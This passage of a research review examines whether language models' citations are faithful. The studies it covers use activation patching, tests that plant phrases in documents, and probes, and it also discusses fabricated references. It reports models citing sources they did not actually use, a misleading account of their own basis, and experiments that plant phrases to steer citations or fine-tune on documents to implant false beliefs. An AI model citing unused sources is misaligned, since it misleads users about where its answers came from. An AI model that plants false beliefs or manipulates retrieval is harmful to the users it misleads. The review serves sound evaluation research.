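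In layers 10 to 20 of the model's 32, many attention heads and feed-forward networks each contribute a little. These contributions are easier to disrupt than to reproduce. When the researchers replaced the output of one head in layer 15 with its output from the irrelevant run, the preference for citing fell by over 60%. In the example above, that would lower the difference from 4 to about 0.4, leaving only a slight preference for citing. Patching a single head in the other direction typically restored only 10% to 30% of the preference. That would raise −2 to between −1.4 and −0.2, and the model would still end the sentence. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that these layers combine several checks that must all succeed. This remains a hypothesis, because they patched individual components and did not trace the connections between them.

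The model combines these results at the last token of the answer, where a feed-forward network in layer 16 and an attention head in layer 24 raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's. This measure cannot show whether they promote the citation or only suppress the full stop that would end the sentence.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues, particularly matching names. One result supports this quite directly. Copying the first feed-forward network's output at "Uganda" into the irrelevant run pushed the model towards citing, even though this is a little like writing "Uganda" into the irrelevant document, which would then give the country the wrong capital.

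The relevant document always named the subject of the question, and the irrelevant one was about a different fact, so the experiment can't show whether the model would cite a sentence about Uganda's lakes. The activation at "Uganda" in the question could also carry more than a flag, because the model has already processed the document's information about the country.

### Turning citation up and down

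To test whether these components control citing, van Dort and Heuss scaled the components' outputs up or down. In cases where the model had not cited a relevant document, multiplying the outputs of the components that favour citing by 1.2 recovered over 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. In 13 cases where the model had cited an irrelevant document, multiplying the outputs of the components that citing depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of the citations and made the answers slightly less accurate.

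The same adjustment works less well when nobody has sorted the cases beforehand. Across all the PopQA questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations with relevant documents but also slightly more spurious ones with irrelevant documents. Weakening them reduced both. The best compromise was to strengthen them by a factor of only 1.1. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, and adjusting them does not make the model much better at recognising when a citation is justified.

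They then tried the adjustment, with the same set of components, on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several documents. A citation counted as correct only if the model cited every required document and no others. The share of correct citations rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, or from roughly 7 questions to 163. The model still failed on more than 97% of the questions, though some failures were only in format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of using brackets.

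### Does citing depend on answering?

Using patching, Van Dort and Heuss found that the activation at the answer, where the model produces "Kampala", was not among the most decisive for citation. They had expected a faithful citing process to depend strongly on it. They argue that the model may run a separate process alongside answering, which checks whether the document and the question match and adds a citation if they do. The citation would then appear whether the model had read "Kampala" in the document or remembered it.

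The patching result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The model probably learned the capital of Uganda in training, so it may have answered from memory in both runs. If so, the answer had the same source in both, and patching between them could not reveal a signal for that source. Even if there is one, restoring it alone might have little effect, because the citation seems to require several conditions at once.

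The HotpotQA results also suggest that the two processes overlap. Strengthening the citation components raised the share of correct answers from 0.55 to 0.64. If those components only placed brackets, the answers should not have improved, so some of them may help the model use the documents in general.

The prompt also tells the model to cite a relevant document, so a model that checks relevance before citing is partly following instructions. It might cite differently if the prompt simply asked for sources. And because the model is given only one document, it never has to choose which of several to cite.

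To settle the question, researchers would have to map how the same model produces its answer and compare the two sets of components. Van Dort and Heuss did not do this. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) offers a method for part of it, measuring how the output of each head and feed-forward network changes when the most relevant sentence is removed from the context. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers. Applying the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would show whether the head in layer 15, for example, also helps to carry the answer from the document. Repeating the patching on facts that the model does not know would also help.

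### Measuring unfaithful citations

Wallat and colleagues introduced the distinction between correct and faithful citations in a December 2024 paper. Earlier work on citations had often called an answer faithful if the cited document supported it. Wallat and colleagues used "correct" for that property and took the causal sense of "faithful" from research on explanations, where a faithful explanation reflects how a model reached its prediction.

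In the published version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) give two conditions that a faithful citation must meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach it in another way. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

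The researchers tested the second condition on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. For one question, the model answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two documents. They then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as a third source.

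Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, which had to give exactly one citation per sentence. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

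Abbas and colleagues tested something close to the first condition by editing numbers and dates in the documents. When they replaced the founding date of the Seljuk Empire with 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the true date, 1037, and cited two of the edited passages for it. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967. This false answer shows that the model took the date from the passages it cited.

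| What the researchers counted | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of a random document after planting a phrase in it | Command-R+ | 12% |
| Citations of a relevant but previously uncited document after planting a phrase in it | Command-R+ | 57% |
| Citations that moved to a previously uncited passage after planting four words in it | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9% to 14.8%, depending on the dataset |
| Claims that kept the original value after an edit to the documents | Six open models | 1.2% to 15.7%, depending on the model |

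The planted phrases show that word matching can determine a citation, which fits the mechanism van Dort and Heuss found. But the first three rates do not measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may well have used the passage about Ledger in the original run. The test only shows that a misleading phrase could attract the citation afterwards.

Khan and Bhuyan also point out a more charitable interpretation. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the edited passage did contain the model's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction. This interpretation is more convincing for a complete statement than for a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't say which role Ledger plays. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often each interpretation applied.

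The gap between 57% and 14.8% has several possible causes, including differences between the models. Command-R+ could cite several documents per statement, and cited about three on average, so it could add the altered document without dropping the others, while Qwen had to replace one citation with another. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case.

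Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training for accuracy makes citation more faithful, using three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents was harder to mislead than the original model, and one did 3 points worse on one of the four datasets. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a change of about 7 points. The rewards did not depend on which passage an agent cited, so training did not push the agents toward citing the right one.

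### When a remembered answer has a citation

The rates that Abbas and colleagues measured address the original question more directly, because their edits test whether an answer depends on the documents. Their first results were about twice as high for some models, because they had changed the dates in the passages but not in the passages' titles. A model could repeat the year from a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to be answering from memory. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

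Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, perhaps because larger models remember more facts. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the false value from the edited passages but added an objection. For example, it dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029 and added that the dates seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the context.

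The models added citations to remembered claims about as often as to claims from the passages. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a source for between 89% and 100% of remembered claims, within a few points of their rate for claims from the passages. If these models have an internal signal for where an answer came from, as the probes for prompt and memory suggest, it doesn't seem to stop them from citing when they answer from memory.

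Checking whether the passage supports the claim also failed to separate remembered claims from the others. Many automatic evaluations do this check with an entailment classifier, a separate model that predicts whether one text implies another. Abbas and colleagues applied one to all the retrieved passages and took the highest score for each claim. The AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55, no better than chance. Three other classifiers did no better overall. For Qwen2.5-7B, scoring each claim against only the cited passage gave an AUC of 0.53.

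Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. The argument is good for ordinary use, where the passages rarely contradict what the model learned in training.

But it does not explain their result, because they had edited the passages to contradict the remembered answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage containing the claimed value, while 96.5% of the cited claims from the context did. A classifier that compared the dates properly should have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the one tested gave the remembered claims a higher average score. The experiment therefore shows that these classifiers missed plain contradictions. The argument that even a perfect check of support would miss unfaithful citations rests on the definitions, not on this measurement.

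### Citations that the source contradicts

Citations can also fail more obviously, when the cited page doesn't support the answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested newer models on facts that had changed after their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When the models searched a fixed set of web results, 1.0% to 9.4% of their answers cited a page that contradicted the answer. Walters and colleagues call these citations unfaithful, but their test measured correctness.

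Many of these failures occurred when the model relied only on the short extracts in the search results, without opening a page. When it opened no page, 6.4% of its answers cited a page that contradicted them, compared with 2.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Among citations attached directly to the answer, the page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones. Those 27 answers were probably not based on the pages they cited, so many of the citations were likely unfaithful as well as incorrect.

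*Verified Misguidance* (2026) studied 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and found a much higher failure rate. It classed 30.6% as failures of fidelity, ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. The two studies used different questions and standards. Walters and colleagues counted a citation as a failure only if the page contradicted the answer, not if the page never mentioned the claim.

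Walters and colleagues also examined how documents affect a model's internal predictions, using prompts that included a fact sheet with a footballer's old club and a Wikipedia page with the new one. In Qwen3-8B, they converted the activations at each layer into provisional rankings of the next word. When the model wrongly answered with the old club, the new club had often ranked higher in earlier layers, until the old one overtook it near the end. A document can therefore influence a model's processing without determining its answer. This complicates the definition of a faithful citation, which requires the document to affect the statement but sets no minimum effect. The researchers only read the activations, so they did not establish what caused the reversal.

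### Detecting wrong citations from inside

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) tried to detect incorrect citations from a model's activations. They asked two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, to write reports from up to 15 documents and examined the activations at each citation number, such as the "1" in "[Source: 1]". At each layer, attention adds a vector, $v_{\text{attn}}$, to the activation, and the feed-forward network adds another, $v_{\text{ffn}}$. Dassen and colleagues treat $v_{\text{attn}}$ as information from the model's context and $v_{\text{ffn}}$ as information stored in its weights.

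They computed four scores. The contextual alignment score compares the citation's final activation with an average of the documents' activations, weighted by attention. The attention sink score is the share of attention that goes to the very first token, which some researchers think helps a model to combine information. The other two are

$$\text{parametric force} = \lVert v_{\text{ffn}} \rVert, \qquad \text{pathway alignment} = \frac{v_{\text{attn}} \cdot v_{\text{ffn}}}{\lVert v_{\text{attn}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{ffn}} \rVert}$$

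Parametric force is the length of the feed-forward network's vector. Pathway alignment is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A classifier using all four scores reached an AUC of 0.737 on the larger model, compared with 0.536 for the same type of classifier using scores from an earlier method. The improvement over simpler methods was smaller. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, reached 0.670 without a trained classifier.

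The detector would also raise many false alarms. It found 69% of the incorrect citations, but only 33% of the citations it flagged were incorrect. The larger model produced 465 correct and 107 incorrect citations. At those rates, the detector would flag about 220 citations, nearly 150 of which would be correct.

In both models, parametric force and attention to the first token tended to be higher for correct citations. Dassen and colleagues take the higher parametric force as a sign that the model confirms what it has read against what it remembers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, correct citations had lower pathway alignment with the most accurate of three types of classifier, each of which used its own selection of features. With the other two, alignment was higher for correct citations, as in the smaller model. Dassen and colleagues conclude from the lower alignment that larger models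 cite differently, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

None of these scores measures whether a citation is faithful, because the labels came from another language model that judged only whether the cited document supported the claim. If a model remembered a fact and then found a document that agreed, its citation would be correct, and its feed-forward networks might contribute strongly. One might therefore expect high parametric force both when a model checks a document against its memory and when it answers from memory and adds the citation afterwards.

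## Does a model keep any record of where it learned something in training?

When a model answers, it can still read a document in its prompt, but not the documents it was trained on. If it recalls "Kampala" from its weights, it can cite the page where it learned the name only if the weights also hold some record of that page.

### The argument that training discards origin

The sceptical argument that Mills and Bali give to students has roughly four steps:

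1. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and each document changes weights that other documents also change.
2. The changes add up, and nothing in the procedure labels a change with the document that caused it.
3. The finished model therefore contains only the total.
4. So the model cannot recover which document taught it a given fact.

In the simplest form of training, the weights after $T$ steps are

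$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

where $w_0$ is the starting weights, $g_t$ is the direction in which the error on the documents at step $t$ rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

The first three claims describe ordinary training correctly. Experiments can test the fourth, because information can survive without a label. A model has billions of weights, and a sum of long vectors can preserve a good deal about its parts, unlike a single number, where a total of 12 could be 5 + 7 or 4 + 8. Suppose that each of a million documents moved a billion weights a distance of one unit in its own random direction. Someone who knew a document's direction $v$ could multiply it by the total change $\Delta$. The product $\Delta \cdot v$ would be close to 1 if the document was in the training data and close to 0 if it was not, with a typical error of $\sqrt{10^6/10^9} \approx 0.03$.

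Real updates overlap far more than random ones, so this shows only that adding updates together does not by itself erase their origin. The comparison also requires the document itself, which the model does not have.

### Traces of the order of training

A model keeps some information about when a text appeared in its training. Models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in several families of open models and found that the correlation between a text's probability and its place in the training order was typically between 0.001 and 0.1.

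A correlation of $\rho$ across $n$ texts lies roughly $\rho\sqrt{n}$ standard errors from zero. If $\rho$ is 0.01, a hundred texts put it 0.1 standard errors from zero, which is indistinguishable from noise, but a million texts put it 10 standard errors away, which chance would almost never produce. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of a widely used model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped. Its developers said they had trained it on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the training order of the version with duplicates. Ordinary training therefore leaves a trace of the order of the texts, but the trace is far too faint to date any single text. Detecting it also requires a copy of the training data in its original order.

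In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a much stronger signal in a small, controlled setting. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replacing every name with an invented one such as "sjdhf" so the model couldn't use what it already knew. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group after another, with five passes over each. Then they asked about each name in a new way, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and saved the activation at the last token of the question.

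The average activations of the six groups fell in training order along a single direction. The researchers drew this direction between the first and last groups, which guarantees that those two are far apart but not that the other four fall in order between them. A direction drawn using only groups five and six also put the first four in order. The direction was about the same in four fine-tuning runs with different invented names, so it may have existed in the model before the fine-tuning.

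Linear probes could also identify when individual names appeared in training. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, but were less accurate at distinguishing neighbouring groups, especially early ones. Accuracy at distinguishing the first group from the last was about 80% when the names were more natural, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and the sentences were more varied.

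The signal also faded slowly. The researchers trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups shuffled together, so the training did not reward keeping them apart. Accuracy fell from over 90% to about 63%, where chance is 50%, and most of the drop came in the first few passes.

To test whether the model itself could use this information, the researchers taught a model trained on two groups to answer the question "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for about 80% of the names left out of this extra training, so the information is available to the model's own computations as well as to an outside probe. But the model had to learn how to report it, and the researchers do not claim that models use it in ordinary answers.

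Without such teaching, there is little sign that models can report what they learned recently. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on generated documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They told the model it had recently learned something false and asked what it was. With a basic version of the training, the model sometimes named the right topic. But it did so about as often when they told it the information was true, which suggests the topic was simply prominent in the model. The effect almost disappeared when they mixed ordinary web text into the training data and began each generated document with a special marker.

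### Recency, exposure or familiarity?

The probes in *Fresh in Memory* might have detected something simpler than training order, such as larger activations or more confident predictions for recent names. To check, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger sorted activations into bins using six measures of their size and distribution. They kept equal numbers of early and late names in each bin and trained new probes on the remaining data. They did the same with seven measures of the model's next-token predictions, including its confidence. Because discarding data weakens any probe, they compared these probes with others trained on random samples of the same size.

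The matching lowered accuracy more than random discarding did at only two or three of the last ten token positions. In a further test, matching names by how confident and varied the model's longer continuations were lowered accuracy by several points at most of the positions. As expected, probes did no better than chance when the model had trained on all the groups together from the start, when it had no fine-tuning, or when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels.

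These controls rule out several simple explanations, but it is still unclear what the signal measures. Three further experiments narrow the possibilities.

| What the researchers did | What happened | What this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Trained again on one earlier group | The group moved to the "most recent" end | The signal marks first exposure |
| Trained on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 | The group moved further towards the "recent" end | The signal marks only recency |
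| Trained on all six groups mixed together | The original order survived, but less clearly | The signal marks only recency |

Familiarity would explain the first two results, since a name should be more familiar if the model saw it recently or often. It would also explain why a direction separating names the model had seen from names it had never seen put the six groups in order. But if familiarity were the explanation, matching names for the model's confidence should have removed more of the signal. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain the third result, because by the end of the mixed training the model had seen every group equally often and equally recently.

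Whichever explanation is right, a signal of when a model learned something does not identify the document it came from. Each of the six groups supplied thousands of training examples, and the signal does not distinguish between examples in the same group. In ordinary training, developers usually shuffle the documents, so two texts used at the same moment may have nothing else in common. Even a perfect timestamp would identify a document only if there were also a log of the training run.

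One experiment in *Fresh in Memory* comes closer to testing whether a model keeps a record of individual documents. The researchers included every name in two training stages but used different questions in each, such as a person's date of birth in one and occupation in the other. A probe identified the stage in which the model had seen a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training.

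### Labels of origin in the training text

Training does not label each update with the source of the text, but the text may include that information. Several groups have added source labels to training text to find out whether they affect what a model learns.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used random strings as tags for two imaginary sources. They trained Pythia-2.8B on tagged definitions that each linked an invented name to a real person, along with questions and answers about the invented names. If a definition identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra when the definition had the reliable tag, but not when it had the unreliable one. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags but no questions or answers.

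The model later answered questions about the new names better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small, and it disappeared when the tags in the first phase did not predict which definitions were accurate. Training can therefore teach a model to learn more from one source than from another. In one test, however, the model did better with definitions that had a third, unfamiliar tag than with those that had the reliable one.

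The researchers also tested whether the model kept a record of the tag. They asked the model questions about the invented names and trained a linear probe to predict which tag had introduced each one. The probe failed when the tag came before the name in the definitions and succeeded when the tag came after it, though the tag affected learning in both cases. A failed probe is only weak evidence that no record exists, but the result suggests that a source can influence what a model learns without leaving a readable trace.

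The effect of word order makes sense for a model trained to predict the next token. If the source tag comes before the content, the model is trained to predict the content from the source. Citing requires predicting the source from the content, which the model is trained to do only when the source comes after the content.

Web addresses at the start of documents have a similar one-way effect. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. Replacing the site names with random strings worked just as well, so the benefit does not depend on recognising a reputable name and seems to come from showing the model which documents belong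 together.

After training, adding a site name to the prompt changed the model's output. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% with no site name, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site and 53.6% with the name of the message board 4chan. The model had evidently learned something about how text differs between sites. But Gao and colleagues calculated the training error only on the documents' own text, so the model was never trained to predict a site from its content.

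Other studies disagree about which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, but labels for quality or topic did not noticeably speed up training. Gao and colleagues found that short topic labels worked about as well as site names, perhaps because their labels were more specific. Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that they made models trained on artificial languages worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short extract.

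Labels seem to have less effect on whether a model believes a claim. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents about false claims to attribute them to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. The choice of attribution made no difference to how fully the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic.

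Explicitly warning a model that a claim is false may do little to stop it from believing the claim. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents containing made-up claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal in the 100 metres. The model's average rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 92.4%, and it still rose to 88.6% when the documents included statements that the claims were false. Labelling the claims as fiction did not help either. The model largely learned the denial only when it was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold."

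A label may work better if it resembles labels that are common in the model's training data. In an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong (*gabeorosan's Shortform*), gabeorosan found that fine-tuned models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a denial from a credible expert, lowered the models' belief in it significantly.

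Differences in the training data help explain why random tags changed what a model learned when the names of famous institutions did not. The tags had just perfectly predicted which definitions were accurate, and each new name had only one definition. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents that all supported the same claim, so training pushed the model strongly to learn it, whatever the attribution.

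### Teaching a model to cite its training documents

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes what the researchers believe was the first attempt to teach a model to cite the training documents behind its knowledge. They generated 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four fictional people, and gave each document an identifier built from the first letters of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach it to give an answer followed by an identifier, and tested it with questions about the other half.

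Putting the identifier only once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly. With the identifier at the end, the model learned to produce it after a whole document, but a citation has to follow a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this problem. When the model answered correctly, its first citation was the right document 47.3% of the time.

The surnames could have helped the model guess, but it still cited the right document 39.8% of the time when the identifiers were random numbers. Each fact appeared in only one original document, so a correct identifier also named the document the model had learned the fact from.

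Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another method put the identifier only at the end and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This did less damage but made every answer longer. Both methods also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

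Real documents are harder, because they express facts in many ways and a question may combine several of them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tested models on pages from Wikipedia and the wider web, on scientific papers, and on newly written fictional documents that the models could not have seen. They used each document's title as its identifier. Their baseline, Passive Indexing, adds the title to the end of each passage.

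The paper's own method, Active Indexing, adds two kinds of generated exercises to training. The first consists of questions about a named document, which train the model to recall facts from a given source. In the second, the model answers a question using several related documents and cites a title for each statement, which trains it to link facts back to their sources. At test time, the model has no documents in its prompt and must choose its citations from the list of known titles.

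The table gives citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B. For the first two collections, this is the percentage of citations where the cited document supports the statement. For the other two, it is the percentage that name the exact document the question was based on.

| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the documents | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
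| Passive Indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Source to fact only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Fact to source only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Active Indexing (both) | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Training the model to go from a fact to its source, as citing requires, helped more than training it to go from a source to its facts. Combining the two usually worked best. The largest gain over Passive Indexing was 30.2 points, on scientific papers, though about two-thirds of the citations there were still wrong.

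The comparatively good results on Wikipedia without further training are probably due in part to the fact that many article titles are simply the name of the subject, which a model can often guess. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with a precision of 23% on Wikipedia and 0% on both web pages and scientific papers. But the comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1, because it had to write titles freely and the researchers had used a language model to create some of the web pages' titles.

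Guessing does not explain most of the improvement on new documents. In a separate test using only those documents, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity in meaning to each question and answer. The right title came 208th on average. Precision was 56% when the right title was among the most similar and still 40% when many others were closer.

Adding a title is not enough, because a model can memorise which title belongs to a document and still be unable to use that knowledge when it cites. In another test, the researchers asked models to name a new document after seeing its full text, and to name the source of one of the models' own answers. More passes of Passive Indexing raised the success rate on full documents from 27.0% to 74.6%, but lowered it on the models' own answers from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active Indexing reached 95.2% on full documents and 54.2% on answers.

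Active Indexing requires much more training, since its exercises contained seven times as much text as the original documents. In one test, precision was still rising when the exercises reached 16 times the length of the documents.

Even a correct citation of this kind may not show where the model learned the fact. The model learns to associate a fact with a title in much the same way as it learns to associate Kampala with Uganda. If researchers swapped the titles of two documents during training, the model would presumably cite the wrong one just as readily. Khalifa and colleagues designed their data so that the taught title matches the true origin, but the two may differ on the web, where many pages can state the same fact.

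Training therefore destroys less than the sceptical argument implies, since some information about order and exposure survives. But the argument is right about citation in practice, because none of these experiments found that ordinary training leaves a usable link from a fact back to a particular document. Researchers had to teach that link with text in which the source follows the fact. Some ordinary text has the same form, because writers often name a well-known book or paper right after stating what it says, and that may be how models come to recall some published references.

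## What happens inside a model when it recalls or invents a reference?

If models learn references from text that mentions them, they should best recall works that many texts mention. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, found this pattern in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 published papers and asked for as many relevant references as the paper contained. The model had no search tool or list of candidates, so every reference had to come from its weights.

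### How often models invent references

About 43% of GPT-4o's 274,497 references matched a record in a bibliographic database. The matching rules were strict, so the share of real works is probably a little higher. Around 90% of the matched works were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists. The matched works also had shorter titles and fewer authors. Algaba and colleagues expected this because longer strings are harder to learn and to reproduce without mistakes.

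Only 8.78% of the real works GPT-4o named appeared in the reference list of the paper in question, so it was mostly not reciting memorised lists. But it had learned which works belong together. The citation links among these works looked much more like those in human reference lists than those among random selections from the same field. The invented references also suited the topic, with titles slightly closer in meaning to the paper than those of the real works, perhaps because the model built them partly from the words of the request.

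More recent models still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models released between March 2023 and May 2026 to supply it without web search. It counted a reference as fabricated if the title could not be found in any of four indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the prompts, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. For the five models first released in 2026, the combined rate was 35.3%. The task may have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, and there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

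Such rates depend heavily on what counts as fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reported rates from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembled a real record, and counted those below 80 as hallucinated. But a model with web search checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Counting every reference in that score range as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

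Audits of published papers face a similar problem, because extracting text from a PDF can garble a real identifier so that it looks invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) warns of this and corrects its own earlier figure of 17.0% for untraceable citations in 50 survey papers. Still, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in papers from 2025.

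### Asking a model who wrote it

An early study, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a model can detect references it has invented. The researchers had each of six models list 1,000 computer science titles, then questioned the same model about each title. The direct question was whether the work exists. The indirect question, repeated in three separate sessions, was who wrote it. The three answers should agree if the model has learned about a real work and vary if it has invented the title.

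In GPT-4, the agreement between answers about who wrote a work separated real from invented titles with an AUC of 0.878, about as well as the best direct question about whether the work exists (0.887). In ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking who wrote the work was more effective than asking whether it exists. Neither approach worked well in the smaller models. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that the invention may come more from how it generates text than from what it has learned.

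The failures suggest a narrower interpretation. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as the authors, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Consistent answers therefore show that the words of a title lead reliably to certain names, but not that the model has any record of the work.

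Consistency is still a useful clue to whether a reference is real. In Naser's audit, 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in at least two.

### Errors in each field

A reference can also be partly right. Topaz and colleagues found that when models named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the full list of authors only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave such references in about 77% of their responses, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%.

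In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) examined these errors in nine open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles, and collected 108,000 references. They checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue (journal or conference) and DOI (a permanent identifier) against OpenAlex, an open index of research. A model with web search then rechecked the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 200.

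Every model got the authors wrong more often than any other field. When the researchers asked for 15 references at a time, no model got the authors right in more than 13.3% of them. Citation style made no measurable difference. The first two references in a list were more reliable than later ones, which suggests that models tend to start with the works they recall best.

Author lists may be hard partly because they contain more to get wrong. If a model got each name right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a five-author list entirely right only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time.

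### Reading errors from the activations

Chen and colleagues then looked for signs of these errors inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they judged the best of the nine at generating references. They fed each finished reference back into the model with tags around the fields. They trained a separate linear probe for each field and layer to predict whether that field was wrong, and tested the probes on topics left out of training.

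Each probe reached an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field of the reference, but between 0.46 and 0.59, close to chance, on another field. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model encodes errors in each field separately. The probes used activations from a complete reference, so they don't show that the model had this information before it wrote the field.

Some of the probes may have relied on surface cues. The year probe did best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUC of 0.830, and got worse in later layers. By layer 2, a model has processed little beyond each token and its neighbours, so the probe may simply have learned which years tend to be wrong. Those are probably recent years, since Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o's references were much less likely to exist if their dates were recent. The author probe's AUC never fell below 0.892, its value in layer 8, and peaked at 0.935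 in layer 46.

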